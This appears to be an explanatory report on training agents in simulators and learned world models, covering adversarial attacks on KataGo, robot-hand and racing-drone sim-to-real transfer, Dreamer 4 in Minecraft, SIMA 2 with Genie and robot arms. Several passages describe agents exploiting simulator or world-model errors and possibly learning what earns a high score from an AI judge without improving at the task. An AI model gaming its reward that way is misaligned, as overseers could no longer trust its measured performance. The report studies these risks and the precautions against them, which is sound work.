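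These weaknesses may matter less when nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weaknesses before. KataGo was very reliable against ordinary opponents, but its reliability depended on who chose the positions, which millions of games against itself did not reveal.

### Practising the missing positions

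The obvious remedy is to start practice games from the neglected positions. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developers had earlier done something similar, starting self-play games from positions in a famous Go problem and letting the program find the best moves itself. From December 2022 they started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even though KataGo was searching only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it found a variant of the ring that won 47% of games even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

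Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each defence, and rings still worked against all three.

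| Network under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023, some practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

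These figures show that a network can learn to beat every attack it has practised against and remain vulnerable to a slightly different one. The variants that defeated the nine-round network are barely harder for a human player to handle than the original attack. The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the transformer was a weaker player to begin with.

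One new attack exploited superko, the rule against repeating an earlier position, instead of rings. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule stopped it from taking stones back. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network searching 512 positions per move. KataGo had always practised under superko, and its network received a signal marking the moves the rule forbids. But Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. Superko almost never changes the best move, so the network had learned to ignore it, even in the one shape where it decides the game.

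The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. One attacker trained from an early starting point beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think practice against a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully. The difficulty is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation in their nine rounds as learning to resist them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, because a program that plays only its equal may have little reason to explore strange positions.

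Changes to the network keep looking promising until someone trains a new attacker against them. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the original attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 existing games and did not train an attacker against their own network, which had learned from human games instead of self-play. KataGo's public training run, which has produced more than 106 million games, moved to transformer networks in August and September 2026. The new networks play better than the old ones, but given the results of Tseng and colleagues, only a newly trained attacker could show whether they are any less vulnerable to rings.

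## A robot hand and a racing drone trained in physics simulators

Unlike a Go program, a robot that practises in a physics simulator always practises in a slightly inaccurate version of the world. Engineers have two main ways to deal with this. They can train the policy in many simulators, each wrong in a different way, in the hope that it will also work in reality. Or they can measure how the real robot's behaviour differs from the simulation and correct the simulator. OpenAI's robot hand of 2018 and 2019 is the best-known example of the first approach, and Swift, a racing drone of 2023, of the second. Engineers still use both methods, sometimes together.

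### Varying the simulator

The Shadow Dexterous Hand is a commercial robot hand whose motors move its five fingers by pulling on tendons. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to make the hand turn a block in its palm to a target orientation. The hand received a new target each time it reached one, until it dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on a single target, or reached 50 targets in a row. The policy trained only in a crude simulation, which treated the fingertips as rigid, although real ones deform, and turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons.

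To make up for this, the team used domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator drew new values for its physical properties and kept them for the whole episode. The block's size varied by up to 5% either way, friction by up to 30%, and the masses of the block and the fingers by up to 50%. The joints' resistance to movement ranged from 0.3 to 3 times its usual value. The team also added effects that the simulator lacked, such as delayed actions, slack in the motors, position markers that briefly froze, and small random pushes on the block. A policy that relies on one exact friction value, or on a quirk of one simulator, does badly in most of these episodes, so training discourages it.

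The variation made practice much slower. Learning to turn the block took about three years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of computing) in a single fixed simulator, and about 100 years (50 hours of computing) in the varied ones. But the variation greatly improved performance on the real hand. In ten trials, the policy trained with every kind of variation reached a median of 13 targets, compared with zero for the policy trained with none. The sim-to-real gap was still large, since the better policy's median in simulation was 50. Its real trials ranged from one target to the full 50.

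The team trained the policy entirely in simulation but used many real trials to choose the ranges. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) report in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* that the team had tuned the ranges by hand, alternating between the simulator and tests on the robot. When they reran the 2018 policy after changing the hand and its surroundings, its median fell from 13 to two.

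### Widening the ranges automatically

For the Rubik's cube, the team replaced hand-tuning with automatic domain randomisation, which sets the ranges during training. It works as follows.

1. Each property starts with a range of zero width. Its lower and upper limits both equal a value calibrated on the real hand.
2. Every so often, the algorithm picks one property and fixes it at one of its limits. It draws all the others from their current ranges and counts how many targets the policy reaches.
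3. Once it has enough counts for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a set threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a second, lower threshold, the limit moves back in.
4. The rest of the time, the policy trains in simulations drawn from the full current ranges.

The ranges therefore widen only as fast as the policy learns to handle them. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is about 9.8 on Earth), the cube's width from 49 to 66 millimetres, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

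Akkaya and colleagues first tried the method on the block. They gave two policies the same amount of training, one with the old hand-chosen ranges and one with automatic ranges. In simulation the two performed almost equally, averaging 42.5 targets with hand-chosen ranges and 40.5 with automatic ones. On the real hand, the first averaged 2.7 and the second 13.3. These real-world averages are imprecise because each policy had only ten trials, but the simulated scores clearly did not predict which policy would work on the real hand. A policy trained for much longer with automatic ranges averaged 46.7 targets in simulation and 32.0 in reality.

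Randomisation mattered even more for the network that located the cube in camera images. It learned from computer-generated pictures with varied lighting, colours, materials and camera angles. Its average error in estimating the cube's orientation was about 7 degrees on generated pictures and 8 degrees on real ones. A network trained without the variation had an error of only 4 degrees on generated pictures but 129 degrees on real ones, which is too large for the estimates to be useful.

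### A memory that adjusts to the hand

A policy that treats all hands alike has to be cautious enough for the worst of them. But the properties stay fixed within an episode, so the first few seconds contain clues about how heavy the block is or how fast a finger moves. OpenAI's policies could use these clues because they had a memory, a set of numbers that the network keeps updating at every step, even on the real robot, where its weights no longer change. When Andrychowicz and colleagues removed the memory from the policy, its median on the real hand fell from 13 to about three. In a simulator without variation, policies with and without memory did equally well.

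Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the policy used its memory to learn about the hand. They ran 10,000 simulated trials in which it had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about four. After the tenth flip and again after the thirtieth, they either erased the policy's memory, changed all the physical properties at once, or disabled a random joint. Each time, the policy became slower or failed more often. It then recovered over the next few flips, except with a disabled joint, when it improved for a long time but never got back to normal.

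In another test, they trained a small separate network to predict the simulator's properties from the policy's memory. Its predictions were no better than chance at the start of an episode, but after a few seconds it correctly classified the cube as larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, though they had not trained the policy to store this. For the cube's mass it did little better than chance, perhaps because mass matters less when turning the faces of a cube. Policies trained with wider ranges of simulator properties stored more information about them. On the block task, the accuracy for size rose from 68% with the narrowest ranges to 83% with the widest they tested.

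This is a limited form of meta-learning, since the policy had learned to find out about an unfamiliar hand but could still do only one task. Both tests took place in simulation, where the team could control every property. The evidence from the real hand is informal. The hand could still make several moves while wearing a rubber glove, with some fingers tied together, or while someone poked the cube with a toy giraffe. It also seemed more likely to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy's memory could have gathered much information.

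### How often the hand solved the cube

Ordinary software worked out the solution, and the hand only had to carry it out by turning the top face or flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. The policy had practised for about 13,000 simulated years, over several months, on 920 machines and 64 graphics processors. In real trials, the hand solved a hard scramble, which takes 26 quarter-turns and 17 flips, in two of ten attempts, and an easier one with 15 quarter-turns in six of ten. These trials used a cube with built-in sensors that measured the angle of each face. With cameras alone, the hand solved two of ten easy scrambles and none of the hard ones.

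Two successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so the individual moves give a better idea of how far the hand was from being reliable. It completed 268 moves, and eight to ten of the trials ended in a failure, which is about one failure in every 30 moves. To solve 99% of hard scrambles, it could fail only about once in 4,300 moves. It was good at correcting some errors, and would usually turn a face back if it had turned the wrong one, but it could not pick up a cube it had dropped.

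### Correcting the simulator with real flights

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained Swift's policy in a detailed simulator of a four-rotor drone flying a 75-metre lap through seven gates. Training took 50 minutes on one workstation, and they did not vary the drone's handling at random. The drone then flew the real track for about 50 seconds in total while cameras around the hall recorded its true position.

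The recording showed two kinds of error. At high speed, the drone's estimate of its own position, based on a camera and motion sensors, drifted from its true position. The drift was different on each flight, so Kaufmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model that could generate any number of plausible drifts. The real drone also accelerated slightly differently from the simulated one. That error was much more consistent, so at each simulated moment they could apply the average correction from the five most similar moments in the recording. They built both corrections into the simulator and trained the policy again for a fifth as many steps. A second round of flights and corrections made almost no further difference.

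Swift depended on more real data than fifty seconds of flight. The team had fitted the simulator's aerodynamics to measured flights on the same track, and Swift flew 483 recorded laps there during the week of practice and racing.

Swift raced three human champions who had also practised on the track for a week. It won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, and it set the fastest time by half a second. Swift was remarkably fast but not reliable. It lost ten of the 25 races, eight of them because of collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate. Human pilots could slow down when they had a clear lead. Swift couldn't perceive its opponent and took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

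The corrections also limited Swift to one hall. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that it could fail if the lighting changed, because its vision system relied on the track looking as it had in training. Human pilots coped well with such changes. They could also fly on after a crash if the drone still worked, but Swift had never practised this.

In simulated tests with realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics, Swift finished its laps, while a rival policy trained with domain randomisation couldn't finish one. This is only weak evidence that correcting a simulator works better than varying it, because Swift had the advantage of data from real flights, and a team that relied heavily on randomisation won the next important race.

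### Races outside the laboratory

In April 2025, drones at a competition in Abu Dhabi had to race without much of what Swift had relied on. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and allowed neither external tracking cameras nor precise measurement of the course. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, from Delft University of Technology. For most of its policies, the team varied nearly all of the simulated drone's physical properties by 40% or 50%. The team also used real flights to correct errors that randomisation couldn't. A crash or a repair often shifted the camera's angle, so the team would fly a lap with a cautious policy and then compute the new angle from how the gates appeared in the images.

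According to the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), the Delft drone knocked out three human world champions, the first time an autonomous drone had beaten human champions in an international competition. Its fastest run of two laps took 16.56 seconds. But crashes decided much of the contest. The organisers' results list no finishing time for any of its three human opponents, and none for the winner in the final.

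Bahnam and colleagues trained a range of policies, and the faster ones crashed more. The slowest was the most reliable, completing 38 of 43 flights, and they attribute most of its failures to hardware or to software still in development. Their simulator predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it didn't accurately reproduce the drone's errors in judging its position from camera images. A team could use the simulator to choose a fast policy, but would need real flights to find out how often it crashed.

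Tracking cameras seem to have helped earlier systems considerably. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with tracking cameras and was competitive with a champion in an arena without them.

A human, Minchan Kim of South Korea, won the next Abu Dhabi final, in January 2026. He waited for the autonomous drone to make a mistake, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The best-of-nine match was tied 4–4 when the drone hit a gate, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Abu Dhabi Drone Championship highlights advances in autonomous flight*. The drone's team had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the championship.

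A newer contest, the 2026 AI Grand Prix, includes the move from simulation to reality. Teams raced in a simulator from May to July, and the best then had to adapt their software to real drones for a qualifier in September and a final scheduled for November.

### One layout or many

Racing drones fly a course that their developers know in advance. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) studied what happens when a drone flies somewhere new. They trained four world models on flights through a simulated room with five upright panels as obstacles, and trained a policy for each mostly on flights that its world model generated. The training environments differed only in where the panels stood. One model was trained on a single layout, one on five layouts, and the other two on new positions in every episode, spread evenly for one model and chosen entirely at random for the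 other.

| Layouts in training | Success in its own simulated layouts | Success with ten obstacles (simulated) | Real corridor with five panels | Real L-shaped corridor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 99.5% | 54.5% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Five | 88.5% | 55.5% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New each time, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New each time, fully random | 88.0% | 67.0% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

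The policy with the best score in its own simulator was the only one to fail in the L-shaped corridor, which contained industrial equipment instead of panels. It had trained without any change of layout, so it could score well by learning a single room. A developer who compared the four policies only on their own training layouts would have picked the one that failed.

The real tests were small, and three successes in three trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%. The tests also don't show how much variety in training is enough. Training on five layouts was enough for the real corridor, but in simulation with ten obstacles, the policy trained on five layouts did no better than the policy trained on one.

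Zanatta and colleagues also cut off the drone's sensors mid-flight and let the policy act on the world model's predictions of their readings. In one flight the drone alternated between 2.5 seconds with its sensors and five seconds without, and covered 24.7 metres without a collision. The predictions got worse during each gap and recovered when the sensors came back.

### Why walking transfers better than handling

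Policies for walking robots have carried over from simulation to the real world more easily than policies for robot hands. Akkaya and colleagues recount that by 2019 another group had trained a legged robot to walk in simulation and transferred the policy to the real machine. That group modelled the robot's motors from real data and used domain randomisation for the rest.

Much of the difference comes from contact and friction. In the usual simple model of friction, a finger that presses on an object with force $N$ can push it sideways with a force $T$ without slipping as long as

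$$T \le \mu N$$

where $\mu$ depends on the two surfaces. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.50 in the simulator and 0.45 in reality, and the policy pushes sideways with 0.48 of the pressing force. The grip holds in the simulator and slips in the real hand. An error of about 10% has changed the outcome completely, and the fingers are now in a situation that the policy didn't expect. A similar error in a drone's air resistance would only push it slightly off its line, and the policy could correct this at the next step.

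A walking robot also depends on friction, but it usually has only a few feet on the ground, and its weight presses them down. It can measure its joints and tilt directly, and if a foot slips, it can often recover with the next step. A hand turning an object touches it at many points, and these contacts keep forming and breaking. The hand has to work out where the object is, often while its fingers hide it from the cameras, and one bad slip can end the task.

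OpenAI's hand ran into all of these difficulties. It turned an octagonal prism to a median of 30 targets in simulation and five in reality, and it never got a ball to more than a few. Sometimes the edge of an object caught in a screw hole that the simulator didn't include. The Rubik's cube was harder still, because its 26 visible pieces rub against each other and jam when a face is slightly out of line. The first simulated version, with perfectly square pieces, jammed too easily, so the team bevelled the edges until it behaved acceptably. They made only a rough attempt to match its friction to a real cube's and left the rest to randomisation.

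Since then, simulated practice has come to need much less hardware. In 2018, OpenAI needed 384 machines to generate the hand's practice. *DexMimicAnything*, a November 2026 paper on robot hands, describes training runs that simulate 16,384 environments at once on a single graphics processor. These runs still use domain randomisation, and vary the hand's friction coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0, a much wider range than in 2018. The random pushes and missing sensor readings also become more severe during training, but on a fixed schedule rather than in response to the policy's performance. Faster computers make it practical to train across such wide ranges, but engineers still can't predict exactly how a particular finger will grip a particular object.

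## An agent that practised Minecraft inside a learned world model

Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind, practised in a simulator learned from video, whereas the robot hand and the racing drone practised in simulators that engineers had written as equations. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a world model on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy inside that model. The agent did not play the actual game until they tested it. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had also practised only inside a learned world model, but its task was limited to avoiding fireballs in a single room.

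Minecraft generates a large new landscape of blocks for each world. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, craft a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone for a better pickaxe, mine iron ore, smelt it in a furnace, craft an iron pickaxe, and find and mine a diamond. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to do it from the image on the screen, with the same controls as a person.

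### From recordings to imagined practice

The recordings came from OpenAI, which had collected 2,541 hours of play by contractors. The recordings included every key press and mouse movement, and a log of events such as crafting an item. Training had three phases.

In the first phase, Dreamer 4 learned to predict video. One network compresses each frame into a list of numbers. A second, the dynamics model, predicts the list for the next frame from the previous frames and the player's actions. It learns to do this by removing noise. Training mixes the true next frame $z_1$ with random noise $z_0$,

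$$\tilde z = (1-\tau)\,z_0 + \tau\, z_1$$

where $\tau$ runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (no noise), and the network has to recover $z_1$ from the mixture. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes. On one graphics processor this produced 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game itself runs.

Each generated frame becomes an input for the next one, so small mistakes can build up. Models of this type usually predict the direction from the noise to the clean frame, but Hafner and colleagues found that this caused fine-grained errors that grew over long videos. They had the network predict the clean frame instead, which reduced a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video from 124 to 57. They also added a little noise to the past frames during generation to make the model less sensitive to flaws in its own output.

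In the second phase, the network learned to predict, for a given task, what the player did next and whether the task had been completed. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe, and used the event log to find where players had completed them. The training produced a policy that imitates the players and a reward model that can score an imagined episode.

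Reinforcement learning came in the third phase. Each imagined episode starts from a stretch of recorded play. The policy chooses an action, the dynamics model generates the next frame, and the reward model scores it. A further network, the value network, estimates how much reward is still to come, so that an episode can stop before the task is finished. The algorithm then sorts the imagined steps into a set $D^+$, where things went at least as well as the value network expected, and a set $D^-$, where they went worse. It adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reduce

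$$L = \frac{0.5}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-}\log \pi(a\mid s)\;-\;\frac{0.5}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\log \pi(a\mid s)\;+\;\frac{0.3}{N}\sum \mathrm{KL}\left[\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{imitation}}\right]$$

The first term makes actions that went badly less likely, and the second makes actions that went well more likely. The third compares the policy with a frozen copy of the imitating policy from the second phase, over all $N$ imagined steps. It becomes large when the policy favours actions that the imitating policy would almost never take.

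### Precautions against the model's errors

The third term is the most direct protection against model exploitation, because it keeps the agent close to the human play that the world model learned from. It would penalize a policy for using an odd sequence of key presses that made diamonds appear in the model.

As another precaution, different parts of the network learned from different sets of recordings. Half of the training sequences showed a player completing one of the 20 tasks, and the other half was drawn at random from the recordings. The policy learned to imitate only the successful half. The dynamics model learned only from the random half during this phase, because a model trained mostly on successes would produce what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations". For example, if nearly every recording of someone digging for iron ended with iron, the model would learn that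 digging produces iron.

In Dreamer 4, the dynamics model also receives no information about the task, so the task can affect the imagined world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the model might learn that players who are trying to get a diamond tend to find one, and generate a diamond because getting one was the agent's task.

Sorting steps into $D^+$ and $D^-$ probably helps too. It ignores how much better or worse than expected a step turned out, so an unrealistically large imagined reward has no more influence than a small one. Hafner and colleagues chose this method for a different reason, to give easy and hard tasks equal weight.

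The paper doesn't report training the agent without these precautions, so it's unclear how much each one contributed. Kieto's policy for the hero-battle game collapsed repeatedly before Kieto added a similar pull towards behaviour that had worked, which suggests the pull was important for the Minecraft agent too, though the two projects differed in many other ways.

### How well it played the actual game

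Hafner and colleagues tested the finished agent in 1,000 games of 60 minutes, each starting in a new random world with an empty inventory. They ran the same test on the agent as it was before imagined practice, and on a policy that had learned to imitate the same players without first learning to predict video. The table gives the percentage of games in which each obtained a given item.

| Item | Imitation alone | With the world model, before imagined practice | After imagined practice |
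|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log | 97.3 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 86.5 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 83.9 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 26.5 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Practising in the world model raised the agent's success rate at getting an iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%, far more than chance could explain with 1,000 games before and 1,000 after. In successful games, the average time to get one fell from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. So a policy can improve at a real task by practising in a learned simulator, without any real trials of its own.

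The practice didn't measurably improve the steps that the agent could already do well. Its failure rate for cobblestone was 2.8% before practice and 4.1% afterwards, a difference small enough to be chance. If practice in simulation made agents reliable in general, one would hope for that rate to fall towards zero. The paper doesn't examine these failures, but the pull towards imitation may have kept the rate from falling, or the failures may come from situations that the world model didn't reproduce.

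The agent still found a diamond in only seven of the 1,000 games, which is compatible with a true rate of between 0.3% and 1.4%. Dividing each success rate by the one before it shows where the agent got stuck. After practice, about 59% of the games with iron ore led to an ingot (up from 44%), and about 73% of those with an ingot led to an iron pickaxe (up from 61%). But only about 2% of the games with an iron pickaxe led to a diamond, although more than 45 minutes remained on average.

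Two features of the set-up may explain this. The training algorithm discounts future reward by 0.3% per frame, so a diamond that is a minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a search for diamonds usually takes minutes. The agent's policy is also part of the same network as the world model and uses only the last 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds, so the agent can't remember which tunnels it searched before then.

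Learning to predict video and following a plan written by people both contributed more than imagined practice did. Learning to predict video raised the success rate for the stone pickaxe from 54% to 89% before any imagined practice. The plan was a fixed list of 25 instructions, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, that the agent followed during the test. Dreamer 4 therefore practised the individual steps but did not have to work out their order. A version of the agent with the world model but without task instructions or imagined practice made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of games, compared with 16.9% for the version with instructions.

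### How faithful the imagined game was

To check the world model itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The player started from an image and tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat, using a furnace, or looking away from an object and back again. The player completed 14 of them in Dreamer 4's model, compared with five in the large version of Oasis and none in Lucid, both earlier Minecraft models. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to fill in a large structure that nobody had built.

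This is a good test of whether the model responds correctly to deliberate actions, but it's less demanding than training. A person who wants to build a wall plays sensibly and makes allowances for a flickering block, so they are less likely to run into the model's errors than a policy in training is. The policy's improvement in the actual game is better evidence that the model was good enough.

The model was still "far from a full clone of the game", as Hafner and colleagues put it. Items in the imagined inventory were sometimes unclear or turned into other items, which matters because the player has to keep track of sticks and ingots. The model's memory also covers only the same 9.6 seconds as the policy's. If the agent leaves its furnace for longer than that, the model has no record of where the furnace was. This was a large improvement on earlier Minecraft models, whose memory covered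 between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds, but a full diamond run lasts about 125 times as long as the model's memory.

For that reason the agent couldn't rehearse the whole task in a consistent world. It practised parts of the task, each starting from a moment that a human player had reached. Hafner and colleagues report no success rate for the full task in imagination, so one can't calculate a sim-to-real gap like the one OpenAI measured for its robot hand.

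### The experience that people supplied

Dreamer 4 needed no real trials of its own during training because the contractors had already played for 2,541 hours. Its predecessor, Dreamer 3, had no human recordings. *Mastering Diverse Domains* describes how it learned by practising in the actual game while training a world model. Every agent in that experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps.

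The agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) played for about 1,400 hours, by Hafner and colleagues' count, which is less than the contractors did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that agent could read its inventory directly and craft an item with a single command. But it does show that imagination training still needed real experience, which people supplied instead of the agent. That is useful where a half-trained agent could do damage and people already do the job, but it doesn't help with a task that nobody has recorded.

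Most of the recordings may not need to include the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues retrained the world model on all the video but gave it the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 hours. On a scale where 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is one trained with all of them, it scored 85% on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. In a second experiment, they gave the model actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape. It still predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the Nether, a realm of lava and red rock, and in another region, the End, scoring 76% and 80%. However, it had seen video of both places, and a model trained without any video of the Nether did poorly there. These tests covered predictions of less than a second, and the team didn't train a policy in either model. If the results hold for longer predictions, developers could build simulators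 mostly from ordinary web video, with a small amount of video that includes recorded actions.

### Practice in worlds made to order

It isn't practical to record 2,541 hours of every unfamiliar task an agent meets. Google DeepMind's Genie models may remove the need for such recordings, because they generate an interactive scene from a text description or an image. In late 2025 the company had SIMA 2, an agent built on its Gemini language model, practise in scenes generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 plays three-dimensional games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, and had learned mainly from recordings of people playing.

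*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a cycle in which the SIMA 2 agent improves without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model looks at the scene and proposes a task that the agent can probably manage. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model watches the video and scores the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success. The agent then trains on its scored attempts.

The team first ran the cycle in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score overtook that of people who had played for several hours. All of this practice took place in the actual game. The result is evidence that an agent can set and mark its own exercises, which it would need to do to practise on its own initiative.

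For the Genie 3 experiment, the team divided the generated worlds into city scenes for practice and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks were to find something and walk to it, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in the wild. After practice, scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones. The gains in natural scenes show that the agent had learned something more general than the layout of particular streets.

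But Genie 3 also generated the test worlds, and the scores again came from Gemini. If Genie worlds share an error, such as letting characters walk through obstacles, the agent could learn to rely on it and still do well in the test. It could also have learned what gets a high score from Gemini without getting better at the task. The SIMA Team calibrated the scores against human preferences on a small set of videos, which reduces that worry somewhat. They call the experiment preliminary. To measure transfer, they would have had to test the agent before and after its practice in an environment that Genie had not generated, such as a commercial game.

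Navigation is also a forgiving task, because an agent that can see the mushroom can keep correcting its course. Genie 3 would have been little use for practising Minecraft. According to Hafner and colleagues, it accepts only camera movements and one general-purpose "interact" button, so they couldn't include it in their comparison of world models. Genie 3 covers almost any scene, but in much less detail than Dreamer 4's model of a single game, which is detailed enough for crafting a pickaxe. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, lists long tasks, a short memory and precise control among the agent's remaining difficulties.

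### What Genie 4 can keep consistent

Genie 4, released in October 2026, adds sound, more realistic movement and collisions, and the ability to change a scene by typing while it runs. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. Google DeepMind's own page, *Genie 4*, gives a limit of around a minute for continuous interaction. Both figures are much longer than Dreamer 4's 9.6 seconds but far too short for a 20-minute task.

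Google DeepMind also warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated edits, or as the user moves around. Genie 4 can't reproduce real places with perfect accuracy, often fails to generate legible text unless the original description included it, and has trouble simulating interactions between several independent agents. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*, a newsletter article by Popular AI (2026), collects examples that viewers spotted in the launch videos. A castle tower changes from square to round within about ten seconds, and a motorcyclist described in the prompt as bareheaded gains a helmet. These observations are casual but consistent with the company's list.

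How much this matters depends on the task. An agent learning to walk through a wood loses little if a tree changes shape behind it. But to learn to tidy a kitchen, an agent has to put a cup in a cupboard and find it there later. If the cup has vanished, training will treat its disappearance as a result of the agent's actions. An office task would be worse still, because much of it is reading text.

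Google DeepMind says Genie 4's future applications include worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn new skills, and it has begun to experiment with robotics. In one demonstration, a Gemini model writes a detailed plan for a robot, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it generates the scene. This is useful for illustrating a plan, but Dreamer 4 was deliberately designed to avoid this arrangement. A world model that receives the intended steps may show them succeeding because the captions describe success, whether or not the robot's movements would have achieved it. For practice, the model would need to receive only the robot's movements and be able to show the robot failing, for example by dropping a cup.

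## Robot arms that practised in simulation and were tested on hardware

Dreamer 4 practised in a learned world model, but its real environment was a video game. In 2026 several research groups gave robot arms similar practice and counted how often the arms succeeded with real drawers, cups and blocks. The arms' policies began as pretrained models that could already do some of the tasks occasionally, so the practice only had to improve existing skills.

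### A video model against a hand-built simulator

*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared robot training in WorldGym, a world model trained on recordings of real robots, with training in SIMPLER, a conventional physics simulator built to resemble the same robot and table. The two policies, one trained in each, started as copies of a model that had learned by imitating expert demonstrations on the same type of arm. This model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs arm movements.

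An episode in WorldGym starts from a single photograph and an instruction such as "put carrot on plate". The policy chooses movements and WorldGym generates the resulting images, for up to 40 steps. Nothing in a generated video measures whether the carrot is on the plate, so the general-purpose model GPT-4o looks at the images and gives a score of 1 or 0. The policy makes eight attempts from each start, and training compares them with each other. Attempt $k$, with score $r_k$, gets an advantage

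$$A_k = \frac{r_k-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean score of the eight attempts and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the actions in that attempt. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, and the algorithm discards the group.

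Sharma and colleagues then ran the policies on AutoEval, a public robot station that resets the scene by itself, with 50 real trials for each policy and task.

| Task | Before practice | After practice in SIMPLER | After practice in WorldGym |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

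The rates have standard errors of 2 to 10 percentage points, so the difference in closing the drawer may be due to chance. The world model was clearly better on the other three tasks. This is surprising because the policy practised all four tasks in SIMPLER, which included digital copies of the test scenes, but practised none of them in WorldGym.

SIMPLER helped with the eggplant, but less than WorldGym did, probably in part because it reproduces the real scene less accurately. When Sharma and colleagues replayed the same arm movements in both simulators, a version of WorldGym updated with recent real trials stayed closer to what the real robot had done.

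The scoring also differed. In SIMPLER the untrained policy almost never completed any task except closing the drawer, so most groups of eight would have contained only failures. Sharma and colleagues therefore added a reward of 0.1 at each step for each of five conditions met, such as grasping or lifting an object, and gave 1 for success. A policy might get as much reward from holding an eggplant in the air for a few steps as from putting it down. The conditions also suited drawers poorly, since opening a drawer doesn't require lifting it, and practice in SIMPLER didn't improve the policy's ability to open one. The experiment therefore compares two whole training set-ups, and SIMPLER's physics may explain only part of the difference in results.

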